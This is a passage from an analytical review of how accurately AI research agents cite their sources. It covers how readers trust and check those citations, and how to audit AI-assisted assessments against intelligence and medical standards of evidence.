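- **Which sentences a link covers.** A link at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and a link at the end, and the page supports only the last sentence. Three of the four claims fail. If the link covered only the sentence it follows, it would pass. The rule penalises models that cite once per paragraph, so some of the differences between models may reflect their citation style.
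- **How much of the page the judge receives.** For the relevance test, software cut each page to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. The paper doesn't state whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, any claim based on a later part of a long page would fail.
- **The judge itself.** The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions while calibrating it, but report no rate of agreement with people. LLM judges can also be too lenient, as the one at TREC was, so the error could go either way.
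- **The number of queries.** The paper gives 130, but the percentages of queries that produced a cited report are all multiples of one-thirtieth, and 130 queries couldn't have produced several of them. Each model may have handled only 30.

All the authors work at PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. PwC therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

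These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they don't account for the gap between relevance and support, which also appeared in CiteTrace with different questions and a different judge.

### More searching, fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that two of the models could make. The table gives the share of claims that passed the fact check.

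| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant at every level. As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points. The abstract gives this as "approximately 42%", which readers could mistake for a relative fall. The average relative fall was about 53%, as GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

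The researchers blame information overload, where a model with more sources has more trouble tracking which one contains which fact. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. An agent limited to two calls may write a short report with a few easy claims. A longer report may have more uncited sentences, and the parser would assign each of them to the next link.

The starting figures may also depend on very few citations. The tables don't say how many, but 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5 would give 78.6% and 80.0%. GPT-5.4 also declined unevenly, losing 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more steadily.

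In the PubMed test, the share of supported citations also fell as the models received more abstracts. This independent result helps make it credible that citations get less reliable with more material, though the size of the decline isn't well established. The decline matters for products such as Google's research agent, which searches dozens of times. Someone who orders a deeper search should plan to spend more time checking each claim. The researchers measured only the citations, so the experiment can't show whether the longer search also found more true and useful information.

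### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

Someone choosing between GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 would reach opposite conclusions from two tests, each covering fourteen models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini came first and Claude Haiku 4.5 came twelfth. In Onweller and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 came second and GPT-5 mini came twelfth.

The two tests measure different skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly with the guidelines largely because it often left out quotations or didn't copy them exactly. In the research reports, it only had to link to a page that supported the claim. GPT-5 mini followed the quotation format almost perfectly when it received the right sections, but often failed the fact check when it had to search the web.

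| Test | What the rate counts | What the evidence must be | Who judged | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answers | Correct law and valid sources | Legal researchers | 17–33% |
| Ma and colleagues | Citations | The cited abstract | An entailment model | 59–73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claims | The quotation alone | An LLM judge | 22–87% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims paired with a link | The linked web page | An LLM judge | 23–76% |

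The last column does not show that legal tools are more reliable than research agents. If a typical Lexis+ AI answer contained ten claims, each with an independent chance of error, a 17% failure rate for answers would mean that fewer than 2% of claims were wrong. The questions and the products' dates also differ. Even within law, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time in an earlier study that LLRX describes and 43% of the time in Magesh and colleagues' test.

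The rules for counting errors can affect the measured error rate more than anything else. Ren gave the large model Qwen3.5-397B the correct guideline passages and counted contradictions and unsupported additions in its 2,989 answers. By one method, 0.97% of the answers had such an error, and by another, 96.0% did. Ren prefers the lower figure because the method behind the higher one extrapolates from 50 answers and counts sound medical advice as an error if it goes beyond three short passages.

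Health research has no common standard that would solve this problem. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health care studies, reports that their definitions vary. Only 26% of the studies tested whether answers were faithful to their sources, and 14% checked the evidence in detail. People graded the answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the graders agreed.

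## How citations affect readers' trust

A bad citation does little harm if the reader notices it. The reader is the last part of the system, and decides how much to trust the cited text and whether to adopt its answer. Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate an answer, and they measure the decision by recording whether people adopt it. Ideally, citations would make people adopt more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

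### Relevant and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether readers' trust depends on what a citation points to. (This is a different group from the Ding and colleagues who compared support checkers.) Each of their 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own, and it answered in up to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links to the top Google results for the answer, and the rest got links to pages the software had found for other people's questions.

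On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Even the relevant citations did not influence the answers, because the software searched for them afterwards.

In a regression that controlled for age, education and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than none, although the gap in the raw averages is nearer 0.25. According to the paper's abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but this regression doesn't directly compare random citations with none. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The experiment is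 therefore good evidence that citations raise trust, but only weak evidence that random ones do.

The effect also depends on the type of question. In *Trust Me on This*, a controlled study by Łajewska and Balog (2026), naming sources for factual and technical questions raised trust more than any other kind of explanation did, but people largely ignored the sources when a question was subjective.

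### Votes for answers with more citations

A much larger dataset comes from Search Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in 2025. They analysed them with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s and can include other differences between two answers:

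P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

Here x is the normalised difference in a feature, such as the number of citations, and β is that feature's weight, which was 0.209 for citations. If x is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of votes between otherwise equal models.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27, so users hardly distinguished between them. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

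Miroyan and colleagues stress that the link between citations and votes is a correlation. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. In some of the cases labeled "irrelevant", the model had inferred only slightly more than the cited page supported. Users also voted for the answer they preferred, which was not necessarily the one they believed.

Users' preferences among sources were no better a guide to quality. They slightly favoured answers that cited community platforms and social media over those that cited Wikipedia, possibly because Wikipedia articles are often too broad or out of date for the question.

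### How often people open the sources

Readers could correct for all this by looking at the cited pages, but most don't.

| Setting | What counts as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary | Clicking one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits |
| Participants' own questions to a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
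| User study of ChatGPT | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Difficult factual questions, online experiment | Clicking at least one of three sources | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Question-answering with ChatGPT, thinking aloud | Clicking a source | 63.8% |

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with an AI summary and 15% of pages without one. The researchers collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw. Many everyday searches also aren't worth checking, so not clicking doesn't necessarily show trust in the summary.

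The ChatGPT figure comes from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), where ChatGPT had the highest rate of the systems tested. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

The last two rows come from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the online experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a source. The 16 people who thought aloud clicked much more often, possibly because they knew that someone was studying them.

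None of these participants had to sign off a legal memo or a clinical guideline, and professionals who do may check citations more. But in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a survey of peer reviewers, 96 of 203 said that verifying citations took substantial mental effort.

### What happens when they do

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this result doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, likewise found that people with less trust in the system used the underlying evidence more.

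When people did check random citations, the citations no longer raised trust. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, though the difference could be due to chance. Discovering a random citation didn't significantly lower people's trust in the chatbot's next few answers.

Opening a source helps, but less than one might expect. When the AI's answer was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants got the question right 37.0% of the time if they clicked a source and 24.2% if they didn't. So even those who clicked adopted the wrong answer in 63% of cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. (People chose whether to click, so some of the 13-point gap may reflect who they were.)

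For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make people feel they needed to check them. Those who did fact-check often went to the same sources as the AI, which can reveal a misquotation but not an error in the source.

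### Dense claims and persuasion

The number of specific claims in an answer may matter as much as its citations in making it look well researched. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' agreement with a statement, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group.

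Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, more than with any other strategy tested, such as storytelling. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers varied the instructions rather than the number of claims, so other features of a fact-based argument may have contributed. But a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), also suggests that making more claims increases persuasion. Limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to human levels, and human persuaders who made more claims also changed more minds.

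The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
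| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |

In the most persuasive conditions, people heard seven times as many false claims but also three times as many accurate ones, and someone who changes their mind after fifteen relevant facts may be right to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims added persuasive power once they accounted for the total number of claims, so the results don't show that the models persuaded people by deceiving them. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

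These were political conversations, not cited reports. Still, a dense report that convinces a reviewer may contain more errors as well as more information.

### When sources help readers reject wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence that sources can improve decisions. The 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

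| What Theta gave | People who adopted a correct answer | People who adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People adopted wrong answers so readily partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Sources alone improved both figures. An explanation made people more likely to adopt the answer whether or not it was correct. Most AI reports resemble the last row, where the sources only offset the effect of the explanation, so people adopted wrong answers about as often as when Theta gave no reasons.

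Whether leaving out the explanation helps depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, showing only sources would lead to more correct decisions only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, leaving out the explanation would cause more errors than it prevented.

The benefit also depends on good sources. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Much of the evidence on real systems in earlier sections concerns citations that don't support the claims they're attached to.

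People also adopted wrong answers less often when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations). For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

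*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that citations linking claims about data to the steps of the analysis made correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect ones less accurate, compared with no explanation. Showing people the code was less effective at exposing incorrect claims, perhaps because it was harder to follow.

Evidence on stated uncertainty is more mixed. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with various confidence labels or sources, and others had neither. The labels and sources both had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In interviews, some people thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right,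 and others thought it meant how much of the answer came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text made people follow the AI less when it was wrong but reject more correct answers.

### Counting the errors that readers catch

A reviewer's impression that a report is thorough doesn't show whether its sources support its claims. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. Experts objected to a cited source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined, and the quality of an answer did not indicate whether its sources were trustworthy.

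Showing the supporting quotation beside each claim saves the reader a click, but developers should test whether it also improves checking. They should give people answers with known errors and count both the errors they catch and the correct claims they reject, because a reader who rejects everything would catch every error.

*eTracer* (2026) includes a test in which 30 people read AI answers beside the source documents and decided whether to accept each sentence as written. For 20 of the 35 sentences, the documents contained both supporting and contradicting passages, so accepting the sentence meant missing a conflict.

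| What readers saw | Conflicts caught |
|---|---|
| The answer and the full documents | 27.9% |
| The same, with supporting passages highlighted | 23.4% |
| The same, with supporting and contradicting passages highlighted | 51.9% |

Highlighting only the supporting passages didn't help readers find conflicts. It may have made them slightly worse at it than no highlighting, but the difference was not significant. Highlighting the contradicting passages as well more than doubled the share of conflicts they caught, and they also accepted more of the sound sentences. This matters in cases like the changed tax threshold, where an old guide supports the answer but a new regulation contradicts it.

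People marked the highlighted passages by hand, so software that has to find them would probably do worse. Even with this near-ideal highlighting, readers accepted almost half of the sentences that the documents contradicted.

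## From sourced facts to analytic judgements

A support check compares a statement with a passage. That doesn't work for a judgement, because by definition no single passage states it. Someone also has to check the reasoning, which can be bad even when every fact in the report is cited correctly.

### Four facts and a missing premise

Suppose a health ministry buys most of its insulin from an invented company, Halden, and asks a research agent for signs that Halden is in financial trouble. The agent finds four:

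1. Halden announced in March that it was closing one of its two factories.
2. A stock exchange filing shows that its finance director resigned in May.
3. Exchange data show that its share price has fallen by 40% since January.
4. Three newspapers reported in June that Halden was discussing its debts with its banks.

The agent concludes: "Halden is very likely to become insolvent within a year, so the ministry should find another supplier."

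All four statements are true, and the sources support them. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that companies with these four signs usually become insolvent within a year. The agent neither states that premise nor gives evidence for it. Once stated, it looks doubtful, because healthy companies also close factories, lose directors and talk to their banks.

An automatic support checker wouldn't help much here, because it would probably mark the conclusion as unsupported but might do the same to a sound inference.

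### Leading questions and missing context

The ministry asked for signs of trouble, so the agent searched for them. Suppose Halden also announced in April that a new bank loan covers all its debts for the next two years. The search might rank that announcement too low, or the agent might read it and leave it out. Either way, the four original citations would still pass every check.

Wong and colleagues studied this problem in medicine. They put 178 queries to two AI search products, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. They then used GPT-4o to classify the answers and spot-checked its labels themselves.

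| Query | What the answer should mention | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a disputed diagnosis | That doctors dispute it | 100% | 100% |
| The symptoms of a disputed diagnosis | That doctors dispute it | 56% | 69% |
| The complications of a procedure | Any statistics on how common they are | 4% | 5% |
| The complications of a procedure | The procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

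People who ask about symptoms probably believe the condition exists, so they need the warning most. The study covered only 13 disputed diagnoses, and Perplexity's 69% comes from at most 26 answers.

The researchers also asked why each of 28 procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. They compared the cited pages using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages both answers cited divided by the total number of different pages cited. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, the two would share about three pages on Google and five on Perplexity. Some of the difference between the paired answers' citations may be ordinary variation, since any rewording can change search results. But even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it.

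In one example, a patient asks whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer mentions that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. This is in the cited source, but the answer omits the source's point that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. Another answer, on medical treatment for transgender teenagers, cites the American College of Pediatricians without disclosing that it is a socially conservative advocacy group.

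Wong and colleagues judged the answers but didn't test what patients understood from them. Perplexity was running on a version of Llama 3.1 at the time, so the percentages may not describe current products. Neither limitation affects the mastectomy example, because the answer leaves out the fact that matters most to the decision.

As a remedy, they propose building systems that infer why someone is asking, what each source was meant to convey and how the reader will probably interpret the answer. One starting point is the Rational Speech Acts framework, which treats a question as an action by a person with beliefs and goals, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate those beliefs and goals. A system could then infer that a person asking about symptoms takes the diagnosis for granted, and mention that the diagnosis is disputed. They also suggest showing a summary of the surrounding text with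 each cited fact, and explaining words such as "significant". They haven't tested these ideas.

Wong and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that search engines should simply send patients to trusted health websites. They agree that ordinary search is better than the AI systems they studied, but note that patients already use AI and that many lack the time or knowledge to combine several dense pages. The second is that adding context nobody requested is patronising, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and cite research in which showing people information that went against their preferences reduced this bias.

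Neither reply addresses the risk that the system misjudges the reader's purpose. An assumption about what the reader wants is one more unsourced inference, so the system should state it. Some context doesn't require a guess, though. For example, almost anyone reading a list of complications would want to know how rare they are.

### One report in three newspapers

Three newspapers reported Halden's talks with its banks, which looks like strong confirmation. Whether it is depends on where they got the story.

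A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one conclusion over its opposite:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | Halden becomes insolvent) / P(evidence | Halden does not)

Suppose a given newspaper reports such talks for 30% of companies that become insolvent within a year and for 10% of those that don't. The ratio is 3. To update an estimate, we multiply the odds by the ratio:

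new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If three newspapers found the story independently, their ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If two of them copied it from the first, they would have done so whether or not Halden was heading for insolvency. Each copy therefore has a ratio of 1, and the product is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.

The general rule covers both cases:

ratio for all three = ratio(first) × ratio(second, given the first) × ratio(third, given the first two)

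A reporter who reads the first story and calls a bank to confirm it adds some evidence, but less than an independent report would. If that report has a ratio of 1.5 and the third is a copy, the total is 4.5. Three reporters who never read each other's work still aren't independent if they all spoke to the same banker.

A retrieval system can easily hide the fact that several articles copy the same source. Copies match the question about equally well, so the search tends to return them together, and the answer gets three citations. All three pass the ALCE test for citation precision described earlier, because each article supports the sentence by itself. A reviewer can check for copying by looking for shared quotations, shared mistakes or a credit to the same news agency.

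### Rare events and confident wording

The ratios only measure how far to move from a starting point, called the base rate. Suppose 2% of comparable companies become insolvent in a given year, which is odds of 1 to 49, and that the factory closure, the resignation and the fall in the share price have a combined ratio of 6. (We can't rate them separately and multiply the ratios, because the closure may have caused the fall in the share price.) New bank loans are ten times as common among companies that survive, so the loan's ratio is 0.1.

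| Calculation | Starting chance | Combined ratio | Chance of insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers counted as independent | 2% | 6 × 27 = 162 | 77% |
| Newspapers counted as one report | 2% | 6 × 3 = 18 | 27% |
| The same, with the bank loan included | 2% | 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Newspapers counted as one report, base rate ignored | 50% | 18 | 95% |

Counting one report three times raises the estimated probability of insolvency from 27% to 77%. Leaving out the loan raises it from 3.5% to 27%. Ignoring the base rate and starting from a 50% chance raises it from 27% to 95%.

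Analysts rarely have figures this exact, and the base rate needs a source too. Rough numbers are still useful because they show how much evidence a conclusion would need. Raising a probability from 2% to 80%, for example, would take facts with a combined likelihood ratio of 196.

Sometimes the wording alone makes a finding seem stronger. In one of Wong and colleagues' examples, the source described a rise in undiagnosed diabetes from 10.3% to 11.6%, which became a "significant increase" in the answer. The rise was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain it, but many readers will take "significant" to mean "large". In another example, the answer to whether antibiotics cause colon cancer was "yes", although the studies had found only an association.

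### What US intelligence analysts have to show

Intelligence agencies also have to draw conclusions from incomplete and sometimes deceptive sources. US agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out the current rules in two Intelligence Community Directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers reasoning, and a later amendment requires analysts to train in it every year. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers sources. It also dates from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

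The Halden report would fail several requirements of Directive 203:

| Analysts should | What the Halden report would need |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of their sources, including age, access, motive and possible bias | A note on who told the newspapers about the talks |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | The missing premise, labelled as an assumption |
| Explain how uncertain a judgement is, and why | A probability, and a warning that the agent hasn't seen Halden's accounts |
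| Assess plausible alternatives | The possibility that Halden is restructuring successfully |
| Acknowledge significant contrary information | The bank loan |

The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. If a judgement depends on one, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would change the judgement, such as a missed loan payment.

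For likelihood, analysts must use fixed terms that correspond to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The agent called insolvency "very likely". On this scale, the calculation with the bank loan makes it "almost no chance".

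ODNI treats confidence separately from likelihood, because confidence concerns the basis for a judgement and not the event itself. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They could write, "There is almost no chance that Halden will become insolvent within a year. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have not seen its accounts." A reader who saw only "low confidence" might think insolvency was likely.

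Directive 203 also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a list of sourced facts with no conclusion wouldn't be enough either.

Directive 206 addresses the newspaper problem. Analysts should cite the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. ODNI also strongly encourages a short summary of the sources, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the key judgements, and which genuinely corroborate or conflict with each other. For the Halden report, one sentence would be enough: "All three articles repeat a single anonymous account." If a source can change, as a web page can, the agency must generally keep a record of it for at least a year.

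An analyst can follow all these rules and still be wrong, and neither directive shows how often analysts' judgements are right. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that the standards could become a performative exercise with little connection to the agencies' work. It supports the core principles but argues that they need updating for a world with far more data and commercial AI tools.

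### Rules for AI in intelligence work

In January 2025, ODNI extended the two directives to AI with Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which it has since amended to reflect new executive orders. Agencies must design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can still meet Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's output. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable.

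Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security prevents it. But a watermark on a whole document doesn't show which sentences a model inferred. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed a standard in December 2024 on how analysts should cite open sources, including material from generative AI. It includes detailed instructions for describing a source and its credibility.

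More guidance may follow, as ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards in March 2026 to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). In April, Semafor published *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article includes how to tell AI synthesis from human judgement among the practical questions the agencies now face.

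### Evidence grading in medicine

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Panels lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates or indirect evidence, for example a trial in adults used to answer a question about children. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

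This certainty rating resembles confidence in Directive 203. GRADE is more explicit about what raises or lowers the rating, but it suits questions with many comparable studies. There are no such studies for a question about one company's finances.

GRADE panels also decide separately how strongly to recommend a treatment, weighing its benefits, harms and costs and what patients value. The Halden report combines the two steps with the words "so the ministry should find another supplier". That recommendation could be sensible even if the chance of insolvency is only 3.5%, because running out of insulin would be so dangerous. The ministry needs to know how likely a shortage is and how much harm it would do, but the report gives a bad estimate of the probability and no information about the harm.

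### Sourced, recalled or inferred

A system could label each statement in a report according to its basis:

| Label | Example | What the reader should get |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced | "Halden closed one of its two factories." | The passage that supports it |
| Recalled | "About 2% of such companies become insolvent each year." | A warning that the model found no source |
| Inferred | "There is almost no chance that Halden will become insolvent within a year." | The statements and assumptions behind it |

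"Sourced" and "inferred" roughly match ODNI's distinction between information and judgement. The directives have no equivalent of "recalled", a category that is a particular problem with language models. In this example, the base rate is recalled, and it is one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

Some sentences need two labels. "Halden closed a factory because demand was falling" combines a sourced event with an inferred cause, so the software should split it and label each part.

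Developers' published rules for their models already cover part of this. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty where it matters and not to mislead users by deliberately withholding important information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated uncertainty and rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A model can still break these general honesty rules unintentionally when its search misses the bank loan.

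A model can label its statements "sourced" or "recalled", but neither the labels nor its citations prove where a statement came from. Software can check a "sourced" label by testing whether the cited passage supports the statement, but it can't confirm a "recalled" label from the finished text. It is safer to mark every statement without a supporting passage as unsourced, whatever label the model gave it.

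An "inferred" label is most useful when it lists the premises. If the agent had to write "inferred from facts 1 to 4, assuming that companies with these signs usually become insolvent", the ministry could question that assumption. Developers would still need to test whether readers understand the labels, because people in Warren and colleagues' interviews disagreed about what a simple confidence percentage meant.

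## How to audit an AI-assisted assessment

A report still needs an audit to check that its "sourced" statements have sources and that the premises behind its inferences hold. How much the audit can establish depends on which claims the reviewer checks and what the report's producers saved.

### What to save

The audit trail is the record of how a report was produced. Software should save most of it while the system runs, because nobody can reliably repeat a web search months later.

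| What to save | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The question and every prompt, including hidden instructions | Spot a leading question |
| Search queries, with dates | Find gaps in the search |
| All retrieved passages, including those the answer left out | Look for evidence that the model ignored |
| A dated copy of each source | Read what a web page contained that day |
| The exact model version and its settings | Run the question again |
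| Every draft and each human edit | Tell the model's errors from people's |

An audit needs more than a log of the system's actions. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that such logs record what an agent did but not which passage supports which claim. They propose storing a link between each claim and its evidence, marked as "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". They also propose storing the model's reasoning steps, which can help a reviewer find a weak inference but don't prove how the model reached its answer.

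For most organisations, a spreadsheet with one row per claim would do. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, has a good rule for filling it in. The auditor, an AI agent, may not merge, reword or delete claims, and each must appear exactly once in the result, so the auditor can't leave out an awkward one. The auditor notes separately whether the saved record supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The system for drafting scientific papers described in *Paper Pilot* (2026) also logs missing information, assumptions and the decisions of the person responsible for the paper.

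### When only the report survives

Without an audit trail, a reviewer can still open the sources, compare quotations, look for contrary evidence and assess the reasoning. But the reviewer can't tell which retrieved passages the model didn't use, or test whether the cited ones affected the answer. A cited web page may also have changed since the model retrieved it.

Web archives can sometimes help a reviewer trace a missing source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI report that gave the correct price for Synopsys's takeover of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that nobody could find. The Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy either, and the paper concludes that the page never existed. That is probably right, but a missing copy isn't proof, because the archive doesn't hold every page. Either way, if nobody can produce the source for an important claim, the reviewer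 should treat the claim as unsupported until someone finds another source.

### Eight checks, cheapest first

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | Invented papers | A real paper on something else |
| 2. The quotation matches | Altered quotations | An exact quotation that doesn't support the claim |
| 3. Names and dates match | A finding about another drug or year | A wrong finding about the right drug |
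| 4. The passage supports the claim | Added details, dropped qualifiers | A source that is itself wrong |
| 5. The source suits the question | Marketing pages, repealed rules | An error in a good source |
| 6. A new search finds no counterevidence | A court ruling that the report left out | Anything unpublished or hard to find |
| 7. The answer changes when someone removes or edits the passage | A citation added to an answer from memory | Reliance on a source for a fact that the model also remembers |
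| 8. The judgement follows from the facts | A missing premise, one report counted three times | A false assumption that the reviewer shares |

Software can run the first two checks on every claim and flag mismatched names and dates for a person to review. In another example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The cited government page covers the right investigation but gives 3 November as the closing date.

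Passing the easy checks is little evidence that a report would pass the harder ones. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an automatic check of one report's code names, settings, citation files and figures. The check found no substantive mismatch, but the paper warns that it doesn't replace an audit of the claims.

For claims that something is missing, the fourth check requires the reviewer to search the whole source document, because there may be no passage to cite. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found a memo on the retailer Home Depot that called a measure of sales growth "not disclosed" in three places, although the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

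The sixth check works best if the reviewer tries to prove the report wrong. If the report used the query "Halden financial trouble", the reviewer might try "Halden new loan". The seventh requires the saved passages and repeated runs described earlier, so it makes sense only for a few key claims.

### An audit of 180 claims

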